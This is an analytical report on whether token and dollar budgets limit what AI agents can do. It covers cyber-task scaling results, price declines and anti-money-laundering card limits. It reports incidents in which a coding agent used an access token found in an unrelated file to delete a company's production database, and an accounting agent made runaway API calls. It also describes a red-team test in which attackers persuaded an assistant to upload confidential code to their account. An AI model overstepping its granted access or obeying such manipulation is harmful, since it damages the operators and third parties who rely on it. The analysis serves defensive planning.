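The best evidence that a budget limits capability comes from hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the March tests, in which models had to find and exploit weaknesses in small practice systems. They solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million model tokens.

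AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a larger example, The Last Ones, which is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million model tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have prevented all of them from completing it.

The cap wouldn't have stopped the early steps, though. With 10 million model tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps, according to AISI. Whether the cap counts as protection depends on what an attacker could do after breaking into only part of the network.

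Across many tasks, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. If going from 2.5 million to 5 million model tokens adds four points, going from 25 million to 50 million also adds about four, but takes ten times as many extra model tokens. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain this smooth rise by looking at individual tasks. Successful runs at the same task tend to need similar numbers of model tokens. Suppose three tasks need about 1 million, 8 million and 40 million. A budget of 10 million is enough for two of them, and 50 million is enough for all three. With a hundred tasks that need different amounts, the success rate rises in many small steps, which together look like a smooth curve.

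An operator worried about one dangerous task therefore can't learn much from the average. A cap well below that task's threshold gives good protection, but a cap slightly above it gives almost none.

### From model tokens to hours of human work

AISI also found a rough way to estimate such thresholds. It took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and looked up the cheapest successful run for each. It then compared the model tokens used in that run with the time a skilled person would need. If *h* is the human time and *N* the number of model tokens, the results roughly follow a power law,

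*N* = *k* × *h*ᵃ,

where *k* is a constant and *a* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With *a* = 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many model tokens. With *a* = 0.7, it needs about 62% more.

Turning the formula around gives the longest task that fits into a budget:

*h* = (*N* ÷ *k*)^(1/*a*).

The next table sets *k* so that a 20-hour task needs 30 million model tokens, as The Last Ones did.

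| Budget in model tokens | Longest task if *a* = 1.0 | Longest task if *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.7 hours | 35 minutes |
| 10 million | 6.7 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 30 million | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 50 million | 33 hours | 41 hours |

These figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on a single test and individual tasks vary a lot. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main hacking suite on every attempt, with a cap of 2.5 million model tokens. AISI estimates that each task would take a person eight hours or more. An eight-hour task should need at least 12 million model tokens by the calculation used above.

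AISI's own rule of thumb, which is rougher still, is that a one-minute task takes thousands of model tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Even with *a* = 1.0, a 40-hour week should need only 40 times as many model tokens as an hour-long task, so it would reach a billion only if the hour-long task needed 25 million.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar relationship for mathematical programming puzzles. It compares the model tokens used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For GPT-5.4, *a* was 0.644, and human time accounted for about 54% of the variation. The calculation leaves out puzzles the model failed more than half the time, so it can't show how many model tokens those would need, or whether any number would be enough.

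Long tasks are only one reason an agent may need a large budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra work in a bigger task, which a person would also have to do, from extra compute spent on the same task. AISI's power law mostly describes the extra work in bigger tasks, since it uses the successful attempt that took the fewest tokens. A cap restricts both kinds of use, so it can make a ten-hour job impossible and also take away an agent's second and third attempts at a one-hour job.

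### The same budget with a newer model

AISI summarises a model's ability by its 80% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes in 80% of attempts. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million model tokens increases the best models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

The 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours. Under the power law, a budget 20 times larger should allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. One likely reason is that the power law needs only one success with few tokens on each task, while the horizon requires the model to succeed reliably.

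Newer models gain more from the same increase in model tokens. One earlier model's horizon rose by less than three and a half hours, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while the best models gained 12 hours. As a result, the trend over the past year looks about 60% steeper with 50 million model tokens than with 2.5 million. An operator who relies on tests with small budgets would underestimate both how capable agents are and how quickly they are improving.

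Newer models also do more with the same number of model tokens. With 10 million, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed almost six times as many. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports that, on a test of reasoning about long documents, models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed ten times as many model tokens to reach the same score.

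McFadyen and colleagues found that most of this progress came from newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, rather than using fewer tokens on the same tasks. Newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six task sets where this comparison was possible. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

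Still, an operator who set a cap of 10 million model tokens in 2024 and never changed it would have let agents do far more by 2026.

### Where a larger budget adds little

The next table compares evaluators' typical budgets with the larger ones McFadyen and colleagues tried. Where typical budgets vary, the table shows the highest.

| Tasks | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
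|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small, probably because the budgets were already large. Between 1 million and 10 million model tokens, AISI found an improvement of about 25% on these tasks.

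On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 model tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. An agent answering a medical question usually can't do this. No practical cap on model tokens will prevent an agent from giving harmful medical advice, because it can do so in a single short answer.

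How an agent divides its budget also affects its results. On HealthBench, splitting the 10 million model tokens among ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. In practice, this only helps if someone can tell which answer is best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a similar effect on open-ended tasks, where a better solution is always possible. Agents improved quickly at first and then so slowly that starting again several times worked better than continuing.

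*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra model tokens hardly helped even on hacking tasks when AISI and other government bodies tested two unnamed models. Most of the gains came before 1 million model tokens, and going from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing. On the harder set of tasks, one model ran out of model tokens in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the budget didn't help. The model often kept repeating a plan that had already failed, and it solved only about a tenth of the harder tasks.

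The results of the exercise and AISI's March tests probably differ because the models were different. AISI says that models released before November 2025 often levelled off early, and the two in the exercise did too. A cap of 2.5 million tokens saves money on such a model without reducing its ability much, but it may severely restrict the model's successor.

Attack and defence can also respond differently to a spending cap. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave agents hacking challenges and asked them to investigate records of past attacks. They calculated how the same runs would have scored with a cap of 80 cents per task instead of $2.10.

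| Model | Attack, 80 cents | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, 80 cents | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

For the first two models, the lower cap would hinder an attacker much more than a defender, which is what someone handing out access would want, but for GPT-5.5 it would do the opposite. In a separate run, Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek's cap for defence to $4.20, but its score rose only to 73.9%.

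The defence results call for some caution because the records and questions have been public for years. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without looking at any records, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training. If so, a larger token budget could add fewer points.

### The falling price of the same performance

Many budgets are in dollars, so their effect also depends on prices. The price per model token doesn't show what a task will cost, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark and compares models with similar scores. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the lowest price for a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

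The rate varied widely. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software repairs, Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to be sure the price had fallen at all.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also puts the decline at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini wrote about 43 million model tokens to solve 27% of a set of FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same result. Each of its model tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's older estimate, with data up to early 2025, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. It now considers that estimate poor evidence, partly because it did not account for how much text reasoning models write.

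Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that list prices per model token fell more slowly. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Du found no clear trend for the most expensive class, where the fitted curve halves every 3.6 years but explains only 3% of the variation in prices.

This is partly a result of how Du defined the classes. The top class contains models priced above $5 per million model tokens read, so a model leaves it when its price drops below $5. But the finding does describe what a customer who always wants the best model faces: this year's best model costs about as much per model token as the last one did, even though last year's best performance has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are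 often larger and reason for longer.

Customers who don't need the best model can save a lot by waiting a few months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with later ones that anyone can download. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The two did about equally well overall on AISI's shorter tasks, but DeepSeek fell well behind on The Last Ones.

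### What $100 buys two years later

Suppose the price of a given performance falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years, a balance of *B* dollars buys as much as

*B* × *fᵗ*

dollars would buy today. The table applies this to $100 that nobody spends for two years.

| Yearly fall in price | Multiplier after two years | What $100 is then worth at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $100 |
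| 1.7-fold (lowest range of scores) | 2.9 | $289 |
| 5-fold | 25 | $2,500 |
| 10-fold | 100 | $10,000 |
| 31-fold (highest range of scores) | 961 | $96,100 |

At $12.50 per hacking task, $100 pays for eight tasks today. If the price falls fivefold a year, each task will cost 50 cents in two years, and the same balance will pay for 200. The issuer's financial exposure will still be $100. But anyone who chose $100 because eight tasks seemed an acceptable risk would have to cut the balance to $4 to keep that limit.

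By contrast, money on an ordinary stored-value card usually buys less over time. GeldKarte's maximum balance of €200 bought less in 2024 than when Germany adopted the euro, because shop prices had risen.

The calculation could overstate the growth. Epoch AI warns that the price decline may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents, and cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks. The calculation could also understate the growth, because it leaves out tasks that no model can do today at any price, and $100 may pay for some of those in two years.

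### Model version, tools, prices and expiry

A budget can limit what an agent can do only if the issuer also fixes the model, and specifying the model by name may not be enough. Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Mythos Preview, and it completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

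What a model does with a fixed number of tokens can even depend on the customer's account. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the hacking challenges, mostly because it refused to attempt the others. Later in July, after OpenAI had verified the account, it solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the increase to verification alone, since OpenAI may have changed other things in the meantime.

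An issuer who allows a new model should therefore measure again what the budget permits. A full test like the one Jorgensen and colleagues describe, with 107 tasks run five times each, would cost about $5,350 per model at AISI's average of $10 a run. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell one generation of models from the next with just 20 runs cut off at 1 million model tokens, but found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

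Downloading a model prevents silent changes, because its maker can't alter or withdraw the copy. But anyone with the copy and a suitable computer can run it without using the balance.

The agent's tools must also be held constant. In the international exercise, removing a tool for running Python programs increased token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other on the easier set of tasks. Both models usually found another way to run their programs, and their success rates fell only slightly. Giving an agent a more convenient tool could let it do much more with a small token budget. What an agent can do within a separate limit on calls or time, as in Agent Contracts, depends on its tools in the same way.

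If the balance is in dollars, the issuer also has to decide which price list applies. It seems more practical to set the budget in model tokens for a named model and recalculate the dollar amount whenever prices change than to keep charging the prices from when the balance was issued, which customers would resent.

An expiry date limits how much a balance's buying power can grow. OpenAI's prepaid credit lasts a year, and at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, $100 would by then buy what originally cost $500 to $1,000. Over a month, the equivalent figure would be only $114 to $121. But if the issuer automatically renews the balance at $100, the agent still benefits from every price cut, so somebody has to review the amount at each renewal.

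## Cheap actions with large losses: two agent incidents

An agent usually needs a large budget to finish a long task, but it can do serious damage with one short command. In two incidents from 2026, agents harmed the companies using them, although nobody had attacked either system. One agent ran up a bill of about $50,000, most of which a spending limit could have prevented. The other deleted a company's main database with a command that probably cost a few cents.

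### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

The first case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's cybersecurity consultancy. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A global financial services company let an agent read and change its internal billing databases so that it could resolve anomalies in the accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged version of the marker for an empty field, and the tool it used to format the record failed.

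The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

That is about $3.33 a call, or more than $800 a minute. A $500 budget that reserved the cost of each call in advance would have stopped the agent after 150 calls. At that rate, even a $500 cap that took effect ten minutes late would have kept the bill below $10,000.

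The disrupted transactions are a different kind of loss. Churchill doesn't say how many there were or what they cost, and the agent could have disrupted some of them in its first 150 calls. Churchill recommends a hard ceiling on spending, and also suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply. The loop would still have wasted some money, but the agent couldn't have changed live records.

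Permissions can also prevent large bills. InfoQ (2026) discusses two other cases of runaway cloud bills and recommends giving each agent a separate account that can't start large servers or use models the agent doesn't need. InfoQ argued in July that these restrictions take effect when the agent acts, but budget controls only when the invoice arrives. That was a fair criticism of many cloud budgets, although AWS has since announced spending limits that pause a project.

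### One command, nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. A production database holds the live data a business depends on. Developers normally test changes in a separate environment called staging.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account of the first 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the view of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together they describe the following sequence:

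1. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in staging when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage the company's web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account.
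4. The agent sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's API accepted the access token and deleted the volume immediately.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups stored with it seemed to be gone too. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and expected the billing problems to take weeks to sort out.

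Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting harm was the disruption and the manual work. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies then worked on improving Railway's tools.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry, puts the outage at 30 hours, which may be a misunderstanding. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, but that customers were already working again from the old copy.

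Crane wrote that every Railway token can do everything, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones that work only in one workspace, project or environment, and concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because most of these options seem to restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token created to manage web addresses in production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

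The agent's "confession" is weak evidence about what went wrong. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects what led to the action. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, suggested that the right question could also get the agent to confess to something it hadn't done.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions two similar mistakes by other agents. One agent deleted 87 tables after a warning about the database's structure, and another deleted a database along with its backups. Madden, who writes for the database software company Prisma, blames the tools rather than the agents.

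### A few cents against days of work

The price of the PocketOS deletion has to be estimated. The request in the earlier API billing example cost about 7 cents, which seems reasonable here because a deletion request is one line of text. The table below also uses $3.33, the average price of the accounting agent's calls, though that is probably far too high.

Crane didn't give a total for the damage. A very low estimate is $400, which counts only Crane's Saturday (8 hours at $50 an hour). If 50 rental firms also each lost 8 hours of staff time at $25 an hour, and Crane needed 80 hours in all to clean up, the total would be $10,000 + $4,000 = $14,000.

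| Cost of the damage | Compared with a 7-cent command | Compared with a $3.33 command |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5,700 times the price | 120 times the price |
| $14,000 | 200,000 times the price | 4,200 times the price |

A balance of $5 would have covered the command at either price. A budget could have prevented the deletion only if the agent had happened to spend it all first. A budget small enough to guarantee that would have been too small for any useful work.

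If Railway had kept no off-site copies, the rental firms would have lost three months of bookings for good, but the command would have cost the same. The firms and their customers also bore much of the damage, though neither had given the agent a budget or a job. Exposure counts only what the party granting the balance can lose, so it would leave out the losses of the firms and their customers.

### The multiple that a balance needs

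A stored-value card limits losses because no purchase can cost the issuer more than its price. A balance can still limit harm under a looser condition. Let *pᵢ* be the price of action *i* and *ℓᵢ* the most harm it can do, now including harm to other people. If there is a number *m* such that *ℓᵢ* ≤ *m* × *pᵢ* for every action, then a balance of *B* guarantees that

Σᵢ *ℓᵢ* ≤ *m* × Σᵢ *pᵢ* ≤ *m* × *B*.

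For a card, *m* = 1. Suppose an agent pays $3.33 for each ledger entry it corrects, and a wrong correction costs at most $20 to fix. Then *m* = 6, and a $500 budget limits the harm to $3,000. That is more than the budget, but the operator can plan for it.

The operator has to know *m* in advance, and for some common actions there is no useful value. The harm from deleting data depends on what the data was for and whether anyone has another copy. Disclosing a password takes a few model tokens, whether it opens an empty test account or the company's bank account. Replying "yes" to a message also uses the same number of tokens when it accepts an offer of coffee as when it approves the release of a payment.

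Dividing everything the company could lose by the price of the cheapest action always gives some value of *m*. If the company has $10 million to lose and the cheapest action costs 7 cents, *m* is about 143 million. A $5 budget then limits the harm to $714 million, which doesn't protect a company with only $10 million to lose. Its losses depend on what the agent can reach, and raising the budget from $5 to $50 doesn't change that.

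### Charging more for risky actions

An obvious fix is for the operator to give the agent a risk budget, separate from its budget for model tokens. For each action, a service outside the agent would deduct an amount based on the harm that action could do. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Action | Risk charge | Number allowed by a $100 risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery date | $0 | No limit |
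| Email one customer | $5 | 20 |
| Delete a test database | $20 | 5 |
| Refund up to $50 | $50 | 2 |
| Delete the production database | $1,000,000 | 0 |

If every charge is at least as high as the worst harm the action can do, *m* is 1 again and the risk budget works like a card. This suits refunds well, because a mistaken $50 refund loses about $50. But nobody would give an agent a budget that covers deleting the production database, so the charge for that action amounts to a ban. Leaving the action out of the agent's scope would be a simpler way to ban it.

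For this to work, the operator first needs a list of actions. That is manageable for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but a coding agent can write any command. The PocketOS deletion was text sent to a web address, and the charging service would have had to recognise it as a deletion. It would also have had to distinguish deletions made through Railway's website from those made through its API. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the website, while the API deleted the volume immediately, so the same deletion needed two prices.

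Someone then has to decide how much each action on the list deducts from the balance. The deduction for the refund follows from its amount, but the worst outcome of an email depends on what it says and who receives it.

The prices also have to depend on context. Abdelwahab points out that people know production and staging are different even when the API treats them alike. Deleting a staging volume might waste an hour of work, while deleting a production volume might cost $14,000. The charging service would therefore have to look up what each volume was for and whether another copy existed. It couldn't rely on the agent for this, because the agent later said it had mistaken the volume for a staging one, so it would have chosen the lower price.

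### Rare losses and average prices

An operator who doesn't want to ban a risky action could charge for its average harm instead of its worst-case harm. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 causes a $1 million loss. The average harm is $100 per deletion, so a risk budget of $1,000 allows ten deletions.

The chance that one of those ten goes wrong is about 0.1%. If one does, the company loses $1 million, a thousand times the budget. The budget limits the average loss across many agents, but it barely limits the loss in any one case.

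For a large operator that may be acceptable. With 1,000 such agents making 10,000 deletions in total, it should expect one disaster, and the agents' combined budgets also come to $1 million. Insurers set premiums in much the same way. A small company with one agent can't spread the loss this way and may not survive it.

The average is also hard to measure. If agents have made 10,000 deletions without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so the right charge could be anything up to $300. A new model or tool may also make the old record irrelevant.

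Spreading the risk works best when agents make mistakes independently, but agents that use the same model may not. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports a warning from the Bundesbank that agents managing companies' cash could show "herd behavior" if they have similar models and goals. One agent that moves $1 million out of a bank does little harm. If 10,000 agents do it on the same morning, the bank has to find $10 billion, even though each agent paid the low charge for an ordinary transfer.

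### Harmless steps that leak a company's code

Pricing each action also misses harm that comes from combining actions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff played attackers targeting the internal AI assistant that managed a company's code. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub account they controlled.

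The assistant copied sensitive code from the company's internal collections and uploaded it to that account. Copying code was part of its job, and the company had approved GitHub as a destination. A price list might reasonably have set a low charge for each step, but the steps together gave outsiders the company's code.

Company payment controls have a similar weakness. Businesses usually have one person add a supplier, another approve the invoice and a third release the payment, so that nobody can pay a fake supplier alone. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can undo these controls by giving one agent access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments. This can happen even if each permission is ordinary and every payment stays within its limit.

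The operator could price combinations of actions, but a hundred actions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring their order.

A more practical rule bases the price of an action on what the agent has done before. For example, after an agent has read confidential code, uploading anything to an outside account could cost more than the agent's remaining budget. This would have stopped the leak in Mandiant's test. It would also stop a coding agent from publishing a harmless update after reading one confidential file, unless the service could tell what the upload contained. The rule also covers only the combinations of actions that somebody has thought of.

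### What a balance still limits

Ordinary budgets are still useful because they limit repetition, which caused most of the accounting agent's bill. They also limit the harm from many small mistakes. If each of the agent's calls had produced a wrong entry that cost $20 to fix, a $500 budget would have reduced the repair bill from $300,000 to $3,000.

A budget can make a rare disaster less likely by shortening the run. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a destructive mistake. Over 20,000 steps, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A budget that stops the agent after 200 steps reduces this to 0.2%, but a mistake would do just as much damage.

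Other controls can reduce that damage. Google Cloud recommends restricting an agent's powers to fit its purpose and the user's tolerance for risk. At PocketOS, an access token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Restricting the agent's own permissions wouldn't have been enough, because the agent used a token it had found in a file.

Reversible operations help when the agent does need a dangerous permission. Railway's API now delays deletions for 48 hours, as its website already did. Abdelwahab says the website's version schedules the deletion and leaves the volume in place until the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo the mistake. The delay makes *ℓ* in the formula much smaller without changing the price.

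The delay does cause some inconvenience. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer thought that every attempt to delete a volume had failed. Railway's support bot replied that one had worked and that nobody could shorten the 48-hour wait. Delays also can't undo disclosure. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't take back leaked code, such as the code in Mandiant's test.

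For such actions, the operator can require a person's approval. The Daily WTF notes that Cursor asks for approval before using outside tools unless users exempt those tools, and that people, including the PocketOS team, switch such protections off. This setting might not have made a difference at PocketOS, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway's API. Crane wants services like Railway to require confirmation that an agent can't give, for example by text message.

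People are more likely to read approval requests if they are rare. A company might need to approve a production deletion only once a month, so someone can spend ten minutes checking what is in the volume. The accounting agent made more than four calls a second, too many for anyone to approve, so a spending limit is much better suited to stopping it.

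## Many cards for one person: anti-money-laundering limits and multiple AI accounts

A limit on each card doesn't limit a person who can get another card. If a card can hold at most *c*, someone with *n* cards can hold

*n* × *c*.

With a limit of $100 per card, a person with 50 cards can hold $5,000. Low maximum balances worked reasonably well against theft because a thief usually finds one card at a time. They work less well against someone who collects cards to get around the limit, unless something else restricts how many cards each person can have.

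To prevent money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money, governments require banks to identify their customers and keep records. Few people would show a passport to buy a $20 gift card, so regulators exempted cards that hold little money. They then had to consider people who buy many of these cards. AI providers now have a similar problem with people who open many accounts.

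### Small cards without a name

Early limits on card balances often had purposes other than preventing money laundering. In October 1996, while Hong Kong's legislators were deciding who could issue stored-value cards, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Banking (Amendment) Bill 1996* compared the limits in other countries. In Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, the limits on cards from non-bank issuers ranged from HK$702 to HK$1,053 (about $90 to $135). The authority concluded that exempting such cards up to HK$1,000 "does not look out of line".

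The paper doesn't mention money laundering, and its US figure came from a proposal to exempt cards of up to $100 from consumer protection rules. Effross reports that a law signed nine days before the Hong Kong paper had already barred the Federal Reserve Board from finalizing that proposal until at least June 1997. A limit per card is also a poor measure of the issuer's size. A company with a million cards could owe its customers HK$1 billion without any card exceeding HK$1,000.

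In *Electronic Money* (1997), officials from the Group of Ten countries considered criminals more directly. Most trial schemes limited consumers' cards to at most $1,000, or 100 ECU in Europe (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro). The officials had seen no evidence of money laundering through the cards. They expected lower limits to raise launderers' costs and slow them down, but not necessarily to stop them.

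A short calculation supports this. Let *q* be the cost of getting one more card, including any fee. Moving a total of *M* then costs

(*M* ÷ *c*) × *q*.

Suppose each card has a $5 fee and takes ten minutes to buy. Moving $30,000 on $1,000 cards takes 30 cards, $150 in fees and five hours. With $100 cards, it takes 300 cards, $1,500 in fees and 50 hours. Lowering the card limit makes laundering ten times as expensive, but the fees are still only 5% of the money, which a criminal may be willing to pay.

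### Limits per card, per day and per buyer

FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2011) exempted many cards that hold no more than $1,000. This limit applies to each card, not to all the cards in a scheme combined. Because FinCEN worried about "unlimited low denomination prepaid access", it added three conditions. An exempt card must not work abroad, let users transfer money to each other, or accept reloads except from banks and similar institutions.

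The ban on transfers matters most here, because without it someone could collect 50 small balances on one card. Closed-loop cards, which work only with defined merchants, have a higher limit of $2,000 and none of these conditions. FinCEN accepted that these cards were a cumbersome way to launder money, though police had warned that criminals could use large balances to buy electronics for resale.

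The next table gives the thresholds for identity checks in US and EU rules. The US thresholds are from *General definitions* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, as of June 2026. The EU thresholds are from *Customer due diligence*, which is part of the current directive, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which replaces those rules in July 2027.

| What the limit counts | United States | EU directive | EU regulation from July 2027 |
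|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on one card | $1,000, or $2,000 if closed-loop | €150 | €150 |
| Use of one card over time | $1,000 a day, unless closed-loop | €150 a month if reloadable | Reloadable cards not exempt |
| Total for one buyer | $10,000 a day from one seller | Not part of the card exemption | €10,000 in linked transactions |

One exempt US card could pass $365,000 in a year, at $1,000 a day. But the reloads have to come from a bank or similar institution, and banks identify their customers.

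In the US, a shop that sells someone more than $10,000 of prepaid cards in a day has to identify the buyer, unless it has reasonable procedures to prevent such sales. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions regarding Prepaid Access* (2016), the shop must have a policy, explain it to staff, and monitor sales in a way that suits its size. One sale above the limit doesn't prove that the procedures were inadequate. The limit also applies to each seller separately, so someone can buy $8,000 of cards from each of five retailers and have $40,000 without any retailer exceeding its limit. The same weakness arises when three companies check a $2,500 receipt against separate records.

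The EU has changed its limits per card several times. *Risky business* (2013), by the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, describes early limits of €150 for cards that couldn't be reloaded and €2,500 a year for those that could. A 2009 law let countries raise the first limit to €250. The Paypers, a payments news site, notes that a 2018 directive restricted anonymous cards again.

The new regulation limits what an anonymous card can do as well as how much it can hold. Its holder can use it only to buy the issuer's own goods and services or those available within a network of providers, and can't exchange the balance for cash or digital currency. The exemption also requires supervisors' approval.

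For larger sums, the regulation adds linked transactions together. Its article *Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024) defines these as transactions with a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. Five linked payments of €2,000 therefore count as €10,000. This comes closer to a limit per person, but somebody has to notice that the payments belong together. The EU left the detailed criteria to its new anti-money-laundering authority. A business that suspects money laundering must check the customer, however small the amount.

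### The price of another identity

Suppose a service allows each identified customer a total of *P*. Someone with *m* identities can get *m* × *P*, so the service's per-person limit is really a limit per identity. How well it works depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get another identity.

Many online services verify new users by texting a code to a phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracks the price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The Jerusalem Post reports that a throwaway number typically costs less than 30 US cents. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial". *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) puts the cheapest verifications at 8 cents. These prices are for social media and other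 commercial platforms, so an account with an AI provider may cost more.

If an AI provider gives each new account $5 of free credit and asks only for a phone number, someone who can open accounts for 30 cents each could spend $30 on 100 accounts and get $500 of credit. Reducing the free credit to $1 would still leave a profit of $70. The provider could reduce it to less than 30 cents, but then honest newcomers could hardly try the service. The alternative is to make another identity cost more than the credit is worth, for example by asking for a payment card that no other account uses.

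This reasoning doesn't work for customers who pay for everything they use, because they don't get free credit. They may want extra accounts to exceed the limits on a single account, or because the provider wouldn't knowingly sell to them. The cost of another identity then adds to the price of access they already want to buy.

### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its Claude models on a large scale to improve their own. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

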